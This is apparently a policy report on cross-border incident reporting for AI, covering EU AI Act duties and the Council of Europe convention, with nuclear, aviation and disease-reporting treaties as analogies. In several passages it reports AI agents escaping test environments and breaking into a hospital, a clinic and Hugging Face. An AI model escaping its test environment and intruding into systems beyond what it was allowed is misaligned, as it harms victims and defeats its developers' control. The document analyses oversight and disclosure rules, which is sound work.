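The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) quotes the clause, which also covers foreign companies when people in the EU use their systems' output. A foreign supplier must appoint a representative in the EU, according to the law firm Bird & Bird, so regulators have someone to hold to account. The EU does not need foreign governments to agree to these rules, and a company unwilling to follow them would have to give up selling to about 450 million people.

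The EU has little power over a model that a company never offers there. For example, the Act probably did not cover Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 while only approved American organisations could use it. The Act can still apply to some models that companies keep in-house, however. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into a system for the developer's own use, and that the exception for purely internal use does not apply to the riskiest models. The Act might therefore cover a powerful model running in a company's Dublin office, but it would be much harder to apply to one that only researchers in San Francisco use. The Act also exempts systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)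 shows.

Researchers disagree about whether the Act changes what companies do outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes both positions. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and, at little cost, write the fuller documentation only for Europe. The other is that companies will follow the European standard everywhere, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and separate versions for each market would cost too much. The first position seems right about incident reports, which a company can send only to EU regulators, and the second about safeguards trained into a model, which stay in it wherever it is sold.

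### Notice of a large training run

The heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their most advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. *Article 51* of the Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will.

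The second of these triggers matters more, because a modern training run crosses the threshold quickly. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 a second:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 250,000 seconds, or about three days

If the two weeks began only at that point, the notice could arrive 17 days into the run. But the explanatory paragraph in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that training takes considerable planning and that companies allocate computing power in advance. The Commission should therefore often hear about a large run before it starts.

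This is a limited form of oversight of training, and it is already law. The company must notify the Commission but doesn't need its permission to begin training. The company has to show in its notice that the model meets the threshold, but doesn't have to describe what it plans to train the model to do.

A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the systemic-risk category, for example after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It must publish a list of the models in the category, which other governments can consult. The threshold may change, because the Commission is reviewing it and can amend it without a new law.

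Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. Developers may do the testing themselves, and Schwab and colleagues point out that even the EU does not require an outside tester.

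### Three sets of reporting rules

Article 55 of the EU AI Act also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on models. The Act's definition of a serious incident is close to the OECD's, except that it includes all breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, not only serious ones.

This duty is easily confused with two others. One is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply with the Act. The other is in Article 73, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) expressly excludes Article 55.

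| | Article 55 | Code of Practice | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models with systemic risk | Those developers that have signed | Providers of high-risk systems |
| To whom | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The same | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 2 days | 2 days |
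| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate category | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | "Without undue delay" | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 15 days |
| Legal force | Binding | Voluntary | Binding, but with little to apply to yet |

The deadlines in the Code run from the day a company learns that its model was involved. The first report can be short, but the company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta refused to in 2025. Meta must still obey Article 55, but the Commission would have to show that any delay was "undue". Courts can and do decide whether a delay was reasonable, so Schwab and colleagues go a little too far in arguing that a duty with no stated period can't be breached at any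 definite point. Still, a fixed number of days is much easier to enforce.

Under Article 73, an organisation that uses a high-risk system and discovers a serious incident must tell the provider within about 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields. The provider then reports to the national authority, which must inform the Commission immediately and has seven days to act.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Omnibus does not change the reporting duty in Article 55. It postpones the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It does not postpone Article 73 by name, but it does postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so providers probably have very little to report under that article for now.

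The Omnibus also changes who receives some of these reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system built on it will normally report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office then informs the country where the company or its representative is based, which for American developers is often Ireland. That clause does not require the AI Office to inform the country where the harm happened.

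For these systems, the AI Office can now enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff, but only inside the EU. It therefore cannot inspect most of the data centres that train American models. The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to make a code of practice apply to every developer, so the deadlines in the Code remain voluntary commitments by the companies that signed it.

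### An American agent in a Portuguese hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent in California. On 1 March the agent escapes and gets into the computers of a hospital in Porto. The company discovers this on 1 May.

The company would have to report the incident if the Act covers the tested model and the incident is serious. If the agent read patients' records, it may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. If it disrupted treatment and a patient became gravely ill, the incident would clearly qualify. If it only looked at a staff rota, the Act would probably not require a report, although the Code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches might still cover the break-in.

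A company that had signed the Code would have to send the AI Office a first report on the breach by 6 May, or by 3 May if the agent had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations. The two months before the discovery would not count towards the deadline. In the real Australian case, OpenAI gave notice on 10 September. A five-day limit would have required it by 16 August.

Article 55 does not require the company to tell the hospital. The hospital has its own duties under other EU laws, including warning the national cyber security authority within 24 hours and, if personal data leaked, reporting to the data protection authority within 72 hours. Those deadlines start only when the hospital knows about the breach.

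Suppose the company's report reveals that the agent also got into a clinic in Canada. The Commission may pass confidential information to a non-EU regulator, but only where necessary and in line with international and trade agreements. Article 78 of the AI Act also requires an arrangement with that country guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. The Commission does not appear to have announced one for AI incidents. The word "regulator" is a further obstacle, because neither Canada's AI institute nor Britain's has regulatory powers. The American task force that demands incident reports answers to the director of national intelligence, so it would not fit the term well either.

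A warning without confidential details would be easier to send. Article 78 preserves the Commission's existing rights to issue warnings, including across borders, so it could probably tell the Canadian government that an agent had entered the clinic without explaining how the model worked. But although the Act requires companies to inform the Commission, it does not require the Commission to inform anyone else.

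The confidentiality rules give companies a reason to be candid because they protect trade secrets and security interests, as the European Commission's *Recital 167* sets out. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, adds that the Commission has published a reporting template and stated that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. These measures lower what a company stands to lose by disclosing, which is c in the reporting rule. However, the AI Office can also use the information in a report as grounds to investigate, which raises c.

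### The first investigations

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, two days before these powers took effect, Commission officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had privately told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the incidents became public. OpenAI had not mentioned this in its first public account. The Act is a plausible reason why the companies told the Commission early, since no US federal law required them to tell the US government. They may also just have wanted good relations with an office that would soon be able to fine them, which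 would still be an effect of the law.

Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that in October the AI Office sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The office acted on the advice of its expert panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month, though they could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

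Some lawyers think the Act doesn't apply, because the agents were being tested. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a model at that stage is not even a general-purpose model in the Act's sense. (A separate exemption in the European Union's text, for models that serve only scientific research, is less help to companies that train models in order to sell them.)

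A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules to testing, but that they take effect if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources on the Commission's side said instead that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The official's answer has weak support in the text. The exemption for pre-release work does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these agents to escape. The risk assessment argument is better, because Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A company that already sells a large model in Europe can hardly say that this duty ignores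 development, but it could still say that the escaped agent ran on a different model that was not yet on the market. Much may depend on which models were in the tests. If any of them was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would not apply to it.

The dates may also complicate enforcement, because the incidents under investigation happened before 2 August, when the companies already had duties but the Commission could not yet fine them. The companies will probably argue that the Commission can't punish them retrospectively, and the Commission could reply that their risk assessments were still inadequate after that date.

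Any fine would also anger the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission doesn't need a treaty to regulate American developers, but it can't prevent the US government from retaliating.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The convention requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, see that risks are assessed and reduced, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the convention's duties or take "other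 appropriate measures", which gives it wide discretion.

The convention lets governments exclude activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a more sensible rule for an escaped agent than the EU's, because a test that puts patients' records at risk can fall within the convention even though the model is unreleased.

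Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. Signing does not bind a government to carry out a treaty. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it, and none had done so by the middle of 2025. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and the Trump administration has little reason to ratify it. China took no part in the negotiations. Schwab and colleagues note that the 11 non-member states that took part were mostly rich countries and Latin American ones, and that none were African.

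The convention provides for its parties to exchange "relevant and useful information" about AI's effects on human rights, including risks that arise in research or in private companies. A government could send an incident report under that clause, but the clause sets no deadline, does not define "incident" and applies only "as appropriate". The convention also has no compute threshold and no duty to announce a training run. Its risk assessment rules cover AI systems in general, not the capabilities of the largest models.

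The negotiators were writing a human rights treaty, and most rights violations by AI, such as an unfair refusal of benefits, happen within one country. The victims need a court more than a hotline to a foreign government. Even if every signatory had ratified the convention, it would be a poor source of warnings about runaway agents.

### How few other countries require reports

Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India and Brazil. They considered a reporting duty complete if it had a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 reporting provisions they found, only three had both a deadline and a consequence. Two were the EU's rules for high-risk systems, and the third requires Brazilian courts to report harmful events involving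 generative AI within 72 hours.

Canada, Switzerland, Taiwan and five other jurisdictions had no reporting provision. France and Germany had only the EU's. Outside the EU, none of the 20 jurisdictions surveyed legally requires developers of general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The survey leaves out the United States and China, so it doesn't count American state laws or China's cybersecurity rules, which also require reporting.

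South Korea's AI law uses a compute threshold to regulate large models, as the EU's does, but creates no channel for reporting incidents. The only Korean reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines for financial firms, which ask them to tell their supervisor immediately if an AI incident might spread through the financial system. Even if every bank followed the guidelines, the government might not learn that a Korean developer had lost control of an agent. Officials were consulting on a further rule for the most powerful systems when the survey closed at the end of July, and it may fill part of the gap.

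India's guidelines instead propose a national database of AI incidents with no penalties, so that people will report more freely. Schwab and colleagues count the lack of penalties as a gap in most countries but recognise that India chose it deliberately. The choice makes sense for near misses, which companies can easily hide and which no binding rule in any of the 20 jurisdictions requires them to report. The EU's Code defines near misses but leaves each company to judge whether one is important enough to change its safety documents.

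The survey excludes defence and national security, and it does not assess whether anyone obeys the rules. It also borrows some of its categories from EU law, which helps the EU score well. That bias probably does not explain the shortage of reporting duties, since reporting laws in other fields ordinarily include a deadline and a penalty.

Every duty in the survey also requires one organisation to report on its own model or service, and no institution is responsible for comparing reports from different developers. Such an institution might have noticed sooner that several testers were letting agents onto the live internet. The AI Office is best placed to compare companies' reports, because the largest developers selling in Europe must all report to it.

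## Nuclear and aviation accidents: treaty duties to notify and to learn

Treaties have required governments to tell each other about nuclear accidents since 1986, and about aircraft accidents since the mid-twentieth century. These are the closest existing models for a duty to report AI incidents. The nuclear treaty deals mostly with warning and has a mixed record. The aviation rules also let other governments take part in the investigation.

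### Chernobyl and the treaty that followed

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. Two days later, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant, about 1,100 km away. Forsmark's managers first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other Swedish stations were measuring the same fallout, and the wind had been blowing from the south-east, which suggested a Soviet source. Swedish diplomats asked officials in Moscow, who said they knew of no accident. That evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

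That day, Soviet leaders had already been discussing what to say, so an announcement might have come eventually, but very probably not that evening without the Swedes. In January 1985, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had issued voluntary guidelines on cross-border radioactive releases, but they had made no visible difference.

Governments then moved very fast. Experts drafted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in four weeks that summer. The IAEA's members adopted it on 26 September 1986, and it took effect on 27 October, six months and a day after the explosion. It needed the consent of only three states to start. It now has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. (The NEA is the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency.)

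The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986; text from the Centre for International Law) requires the state responsible to tell the IAEA and any country that may be affected "forthwith". The duty applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The first notice covers what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly provide any details it has on the cause, the amount and chemical form of the release, the height it reached, the weather, measurements on the ground, and any steps to protect the public. Each party must keep a contact point open at all hours.

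Although the convention doesn't mention military facilities, it covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes the reactor of a naval submarine. Its list of facilities and activities leaves out nuclear weapons. States may report other accidents voluntarily, and the five recognised nuclear powers declared in 1986 that they would report accidents involving nuclear weapons. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian naval test site killed several nuclear specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russia released few details, and several of its monitoring stations stopped sending data abroad. Without a significant release across a border, Russia probably had no duty to notify anyone.

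The convention sets no penalties for failing to notify. A state that thinks another has broken the convention can negotiate for a year and then go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but any party can opt out of both when it joins.

### Fukushima

The earthquake and tsunami that struck Japan on 11 March 2011 caused three reactors at Fukushima to melt down. Japanese officials were in contact with the IAEA the same day, before the first explosion at the plant. But Japan could not have hidden the accident, because television cameras filmed the explosions.

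The information that followed was much poorer than the first notice. The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, complained within days that he was getting too little and flew to Tokyo to ask for more. In April the plant's owner, TEPCO, released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea protested that it had not had proper warning. TEPCO did not acknowledge the meltdowns until May. It admitted in 2016 that its own manual would have let it declare them three days after the earthquake, and that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". The convention requires a government to share the information it has, so if a company withholds or softens information, the notice is weaker even though the government has broken no rule. AI developers could weaken a government's notice of an AI incident in the same way.

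### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017, a laboratory in Milan told the Ring of Five, an informal network of scientists in 22 countries, that it had found ruthenium-106 in the air. This radioactive metal forms in reactor fuel and is normally absent from the atmosphere. Within hours, laboratories in Austria, the Czech Republic and Norway also reported it to the network. On 7 October, the IAEA asked its 43 European member states for data and possible sources. All of them sent data, and none declared an accident.

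Masson, Steinhauser and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium*, assembled more than 1,100 measurements of air and about 200 of fallout on the ground. The highest reading, in the Romanian town of Zimnicea, was a harmless 176 millibecquerels per cubic metre, or about one atomic decay every six seconds in each cubic metre. But the total release was large, at an estimated 250 terabecquerels. That is nearly 500 times the ruthenium-106 that escaped in a 1993 explosion at a Siberian reprocessing plant, where used reactor fuel was dissolved to recover useful materials. The study ruled out other explanations one at a time.

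| Possible source | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| A reactor accident | The filters held almost no other products of nuclear fission |
| Medical sources melted by mistake | Each typically holds under 10 megabecquerels, so it would have taken at least 25 million |
| A satellite burning up | Air at high altitude held less ruthenium than air below, and no satellite was missing |
| A site in Romania | The cloud came from the east and was already wide enough to reach many stations at once |

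The filters also showed how old the material was. A few held traces of ruthenium-103, which has a half-life of 39 days, against 372 for ruthenium-106. The ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 therefore halves about every 44 days. It is roughly 2 when fuel leaves a reactor and had fallen to 0.00027, which takes 12 or 13 halvings, or about a year and a half. Western plants leave fuel to cool for at least four years before reprocessing it. But the Mayak complex in Russia's southern Urals had an order for an unusually strong cerium source for a physics experiment in Italy, which would have been easier to produce from fresher fuel. Wind patterns also pointed to the southern Urals, and computer modelling by Saunier, Didier and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric modeling and source reconstruction of radioactive ruthenium*, identified the region as the most likely origin.

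Russia's weather service acknowledged on 21 November that it had measured ruthenium in the southern Urals in late September, eight weeks earlier. Mayak denied being the source. Its owner, the state company Rosatom, repeated the denial after the study came out, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Rosatom argued that a release of that size would have set off alarms, and that tests on 250 employees found no sign of excess exposure. An international inquiry convened by Russia ended in April 2018 without reaching a conclusion. Masson and colleagues concede that soil samples from around Mayak, none taken closer than about 16 km, did not settle whether it was the source. The evidence that the ruthenium came from the region is very strong, but the evidence for Mayak itself is circumstantial, though nobody has offered a better candidate.

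Even if Mayak was the source, Russia may not have broken the convention. It could argue that a cloud too weak to hurt anyone abroad had no "radiological safety significance" there. But the duty also covers releases that could have such significance, and staff at a plant that had just released 250 terabecquerels could hardly have known where the wind would take the material.

### Whether detection or the treaty produces disclosure

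In September 1957, a waste tank at Mayak exploded and released more than ten times as much ruthenium-106 as the 2017 release, along with other material. The authorities evacuated more than 10,000 people. The fallout came down mostly inside the Soviet Union, no European network was monitoring for it, and Moscow did not officially acknowledge the accident until 1989. The Soviet government took less than three days to acknowledge the Chernobyl accident, which was detected abroad, although no notification treaty existed yet. No government has admitted responsibility for the 2017 release, even though it was detected and a treaty was in force.

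Detection seems to have mattered much more than the treaty, but it doesn't guarantee a confession. European laboratories were certain to notice the ruthenium, but they could not get into the suspected plant, and the penalty for denial was a few weeks of bad press. In the reporting rule from the first section (s + p × d > c), if the penalty is 2 instead of 10, even certain detection brings the left-hand side only to 2 + 2 = 4, still below a cost of 5. Detection also has to show who was responsible for the release, not just that it happened.

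More modestly, the convention gives officials a known place to send a message and a standard list of what to include. It also provides for help with radiation monitoring for some countries that border a nuclear state outside the treaty. Even the contact points need constant attention. In 2024 only 42% of them confirmed a test message, down from 51% the year before, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety Review 2025* (2025). The agency learned of 178 actual or suspected events that year, some from governments and some from earthquake alerts or the press.

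### Sharing the small failures

Most nuclear incidents release no radioactive material, so the convention does not cover them. Regulators share reports of these incidents through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the NEA and the IAEA run together. OECD countries approved the system in 1981, before the convention existed, and the IAEA opened it to its other members with nuclear power in 1983.

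The need to share lessons from nuclear near misses was clear by 1979. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of emergency cooling water, but recovered in time. Operators at Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design, had not learned of this near miss when the same sequence occurred there eighteen months later and melted part of the core.

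Each country names a coordinator, who decides which events would interest others. A short preliminary report can go out within a month if the matter is urgent. The main report describes the event, its causes, the repairs and the lessons. Only authorised users can read the reports. The NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020) argues that this restriction encourages openness among specialists. According to the IAEA, a technical organisation in Germany checks whether the lessons apply to plants there and recommends changes where they do.

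The system received the most reports in 1985, when countries submitted 231. From 2000 to 2018 it received between 63 and 98 a year, and in 2024 it received 65, roughly one for every six reactors in operation. The NEA and IAEA warn against reading safety trends into these numbers, because countries choose what to submit. Thirty-seven countries were taking part in 2022. Representatives of 23 countries attended the coordinators' meeting in autumn 2025, according to the NEA's *Discussing incident reporting systems* (2025).

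Operators do not always apply the lessons that others share. Some of the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 described repeats of earlier events, a sign that some plants had not fixed known problems effectively. In 1999, flooding knocked out safety equipment at Blayais, a French nuclear plant. French operators strengthened their defences, but TEPCO did not do enough at Fukushima, where the tsunami flooded the emergency generators.

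Still, more than 4,300 confidential reports is far more than AI regulators have exchanged. A separate 1994 treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, obliges its parties to share important operating experience, but no rule sets how many reports they must send. The voluntary exchange works because nuclear regulators license every plant and require its operator to report failures, so the information already exists. AI institutes could build a similar password-protected database in a few months, but most would have little to put in it because they cannot compel developers to tell them anything.

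### Aviation: a right to join the investigation

The Chicago Convention of 1944 governs international civil aviation, and its Annex 13 sets the rules for investigating accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation. It must promptly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, operated, designed and manufactured, and each of them may send a representative. These representatives can examine the wreckage, attend the reading of the flight recorders and see the relevant evidence. They get 60 days to comment on the draft report, and can ask the lead country to attach any comments it rejects to the final report.

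Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Courts can still assign blame separately, but the rules restrict the use of cockpit recordings and witness statements outside the investigation, so pilots and manufacturers have less reason to hide their mistakes. The rules also cover "serious incidents", which are events that had a high probability of ending in an accident. Annex 13 lists examples, such as near collisions. States must investigate a near collision involving a large aircraft even if nobody was hurt. California's AI law and the EU's AI Act contain no such duty to investigate near misses.

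Compliance is poor for a system this old. Countries should publish a final report within a year if they can. In 2023 the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, found that only 96 of 214 accident investigations over five years had produced a report as the rules require, 31 of them within a year. A later count found that 57% of accidents from 2018 to 2023 had a published report. Some governments lack investigators, and some have reason to protect an airline or an air force. When Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, Iran blamed a technical fault for three days, until Canadian and American intelligence made that explanation untenable. Iran still led the investigation, as the rules provide, and six months passed before experts read the flight recorders in Paris.

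### The 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators, with American participation, published a preliminary report within a month. It described a faulty sensor and an automatic system that had repeatedly pushed the nose down. When an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157, regulators around the world could see that the two crashes were similar.

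China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the European Union followed on 12 March. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the design, said that evening that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft and that no foreign regulator had given it data to justify doing so. Canada acted on 13 March, after its experts compared satellite tracking of the Ethiopian flight with data from the Lion Air flight and found similar climbs and dives. The FAA grounded the aircraft a few hours later, citing refined satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

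Most of the regulators that acted early relied on little more than the resemblance between the two crashes, so the FAA was right about the data in that sense. But it had more reason for concern than it disclosed. A congressional hearing in December 2019 revealed that, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts had estimated that the design, left unfixed, could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The country that knows a product best may also be the most reluctant to act against it, and the United States has the same interest in OpenAI and Anthropic as it has in Boeing.

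Other countries could overrule the FAA because each controls its own airspace. The European Commission has a similar power to order an AI model off the EU market, though it could not recall an agent already running on rented servers elsewhere. The aviation authorities also had a description of the fault, because one country had investigated it and shared what it found with everybody. The cooperation was never entirely smooth. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to France instead of the United States, and in 2022 American investigators complained that Ethiopia's final report had left out their comments on the crew's performance.

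### What AI lacks

Radioactive fallout contains evidence of its origin. An air filter in Vienna can show how old the fuel was and what kind of plant handled it, even if nobody at the plant cooperates. A break-in by an AI agent leaves logs, but an address in a log may lead only to a rented server, and even a victim as skilled as Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. Requiring agents to carry a traceable identifier would help with accidents, though a government or criminal could remove it. If a failure stays inside a laboratory, neighbouring countries have nothing to measure, as with the 1957 explosion.

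AI also has no agreed trigger for notification. The nuclear standard, "radiological safety significance," is vague, but physicists measure radiation in the same units, and aviation has a list of serious incidents. The United States and China could start with a list of examples from this year's cases, such as an agent that gets into a foreign government's systems, and negotiate a general definition later.

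A shared record of working together will take longest to build. Aviation investigators have worked under Annex 13 since 1951, often with the same foreign colleagues, and most countries buy and fly aircraft designed elsewhere. If similar rules had applied to the Australian breach, Australia would have led the inquiry, American officials would have joined it with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, and a preliminary report would have been due about 30 days after the breach was discovered. Instead, Australia depended on OpenAI for an account of what the company's agent had done.

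## Disease outbreaks: what happens to states that report

Governments have had treaties on reporting disease outbreaks since the 1890s, and they know that a country that announces a dangerous new disease may lose tourists and export markets within days. The main rules today are the International Health Regulations, which bind 197 states. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, administers them.

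### The duty to notify

The old Regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. The WHO's members adopted the current version in May 2005, and it took effect in June 2007. It covers any event that may become a "public health emergency of international concern", whatever the cause.

Under the WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing such an event. It has 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so three days may pass after the news reaches the capital. The deadlines do not cover the time before that, when a village clinic may be treating patients without realising that they have something new. (OpenAI's 54 days of not knowing about the Australian breach would fall in the same gap.)

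*Global Public Health Security* lists the four questions in Annex 2 that a government answers to decide whether to notify: whether the event seriously harms public health, whether it is unusual, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether those countries are likely to restrict travel or trade because of it. The government must notify if the answer to at least two is yes. It must always report even a single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza. The fourth question means that a government is more likely to have to report an event when other countries are likely to punish it for reporting.

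The WHO can learn of an outbreak from news reports, doctors or charities before the government reports it. It can then ask the government to verify the outbreak, and the government must send a first reply within 24 hours. If the government refuses the WHO's help, the 2005 text lets the WHO tell other countries what it knows, provided the risk is large enough. But the WHO can't make a government's own notification generally available to other states until, for example, it has confirmed that the disease is spreading internationally. According to *Disseminating information on acute public health events globally*, the WHO usually posts an event on a site for governments before it tells the public.

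There are no sanctions. A government that hides an outbreak risks embarrassment, and the WHO can't fine it or send inspectors without its consent.

### SARS and the four questions

SARS, a severe pneumonia caused by a then unknown virus, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The old Regulations did not require China to report it. The table applies the current questions to SARS as if it were still unidentified.

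| Question | Late November 2002 | 10 February 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Unclear, with very few known cases | Yes, about 300 cases and 5 deaths |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Possibly | Yes, an unexplained pneumonia that infected hospital staff |
| Risk of international spread? | Little evidence | Yes, Hong Kong was next door |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Low | High |
| Duty to notify? | Probably not | Yes |

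China would have had to notify between those dates, probably well before February. *Empowered by Information* (Ge, 2025) describes what happened instead. A Canadian system that scans online news alerted the WHO on 27 November to a possible influenza outbreak. China dismissed the WHO's first request for information. When the WHO asked again on 10 February, after reports in the Hong Kong media, China confirmed the outbreak but said it was under control. Later that month an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and infected other travellers. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March. SARS reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags*.

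The four questions would have worked well here. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* found that they catch most important events but also many unimportant ones. The unimportant ones are acceptable while governments send few notifications. AI negotiators could copy the format, since "yes to any two of four" is easier to agree on than a definition of a serious incident.

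### Whether the rules sped up reporting

In *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016) studied 347 outbreaks from the WHO's public bulletins. The median outbreak took 20 days to discover and 32 to become public. After June 2007, when the Regulations took effect, an outbreak that nobody had yet noticed was 84% more likely to be discovered on any given day than before. An outbreak not yet made public was only 18% more likely to be announced on any given day, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

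The law may have contributed little even to the improvement in discovery. When Kluberg and colleagues moved the dividing line to June of other years, they found the largest improvement around 2005, two years before the Regulations took effect. Governments may have begun carrying out the rules early, just after agreeing to them. But SARS had also frightened them into spending more on surveillance, and the internet was making outbreaks easier to spot. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these causes.

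Official announcements did get faster over a longer period. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) looked at 266 outbreaks from 1996 to 2009 and found that governments' delay in announcing them shrank by about 6% a year. Sources outside government announced 39% of the outbreaks first, which is a good argument for letting the WHO use such sources.

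More recent evidence from Africa is discouraging. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* examined 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019 and found that detection got faster while notification got slower, so better surveillance evidently doesn't guarantee prompt reporting.

Ge's study is the best evidence that the WHO's new powers changed governments' behaviour. It covers 151 countries from 1996 to 2019 and counts the WHO's outbreak bulletins about each one. Ge reasons that countries on poor terms with the United States and its allies had the most to fear from reporting, because they could expect more border closures and less help. Once the WHO could publish without their consent, hiding an outbreak no longer protected them. Reporting by these countries did rise relative to others after the reform. Each extra point of distance from the United States,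 on a scale based on UN votes, went with about 8% more bulletins in the simplest version of the analysis and 38% more in the most heavily controlled one. (Strictly, these are increases in the number of bulletins plus one.)

The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Ge also dates the reform to 2005 because SARS had already shown that the WHO would override a government, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the new rules from the effect of governments remembering SARS. A bulletin may also reflect the WHO's willingness to publish rather than a government's willingness to report, though the result held when Ge excluded bulletins with no sign of government cooperation. The mechanism is probably still real, since foreign detection also prompted the Soviet Union to announce the Chernobyl accident.

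### What reporting costs

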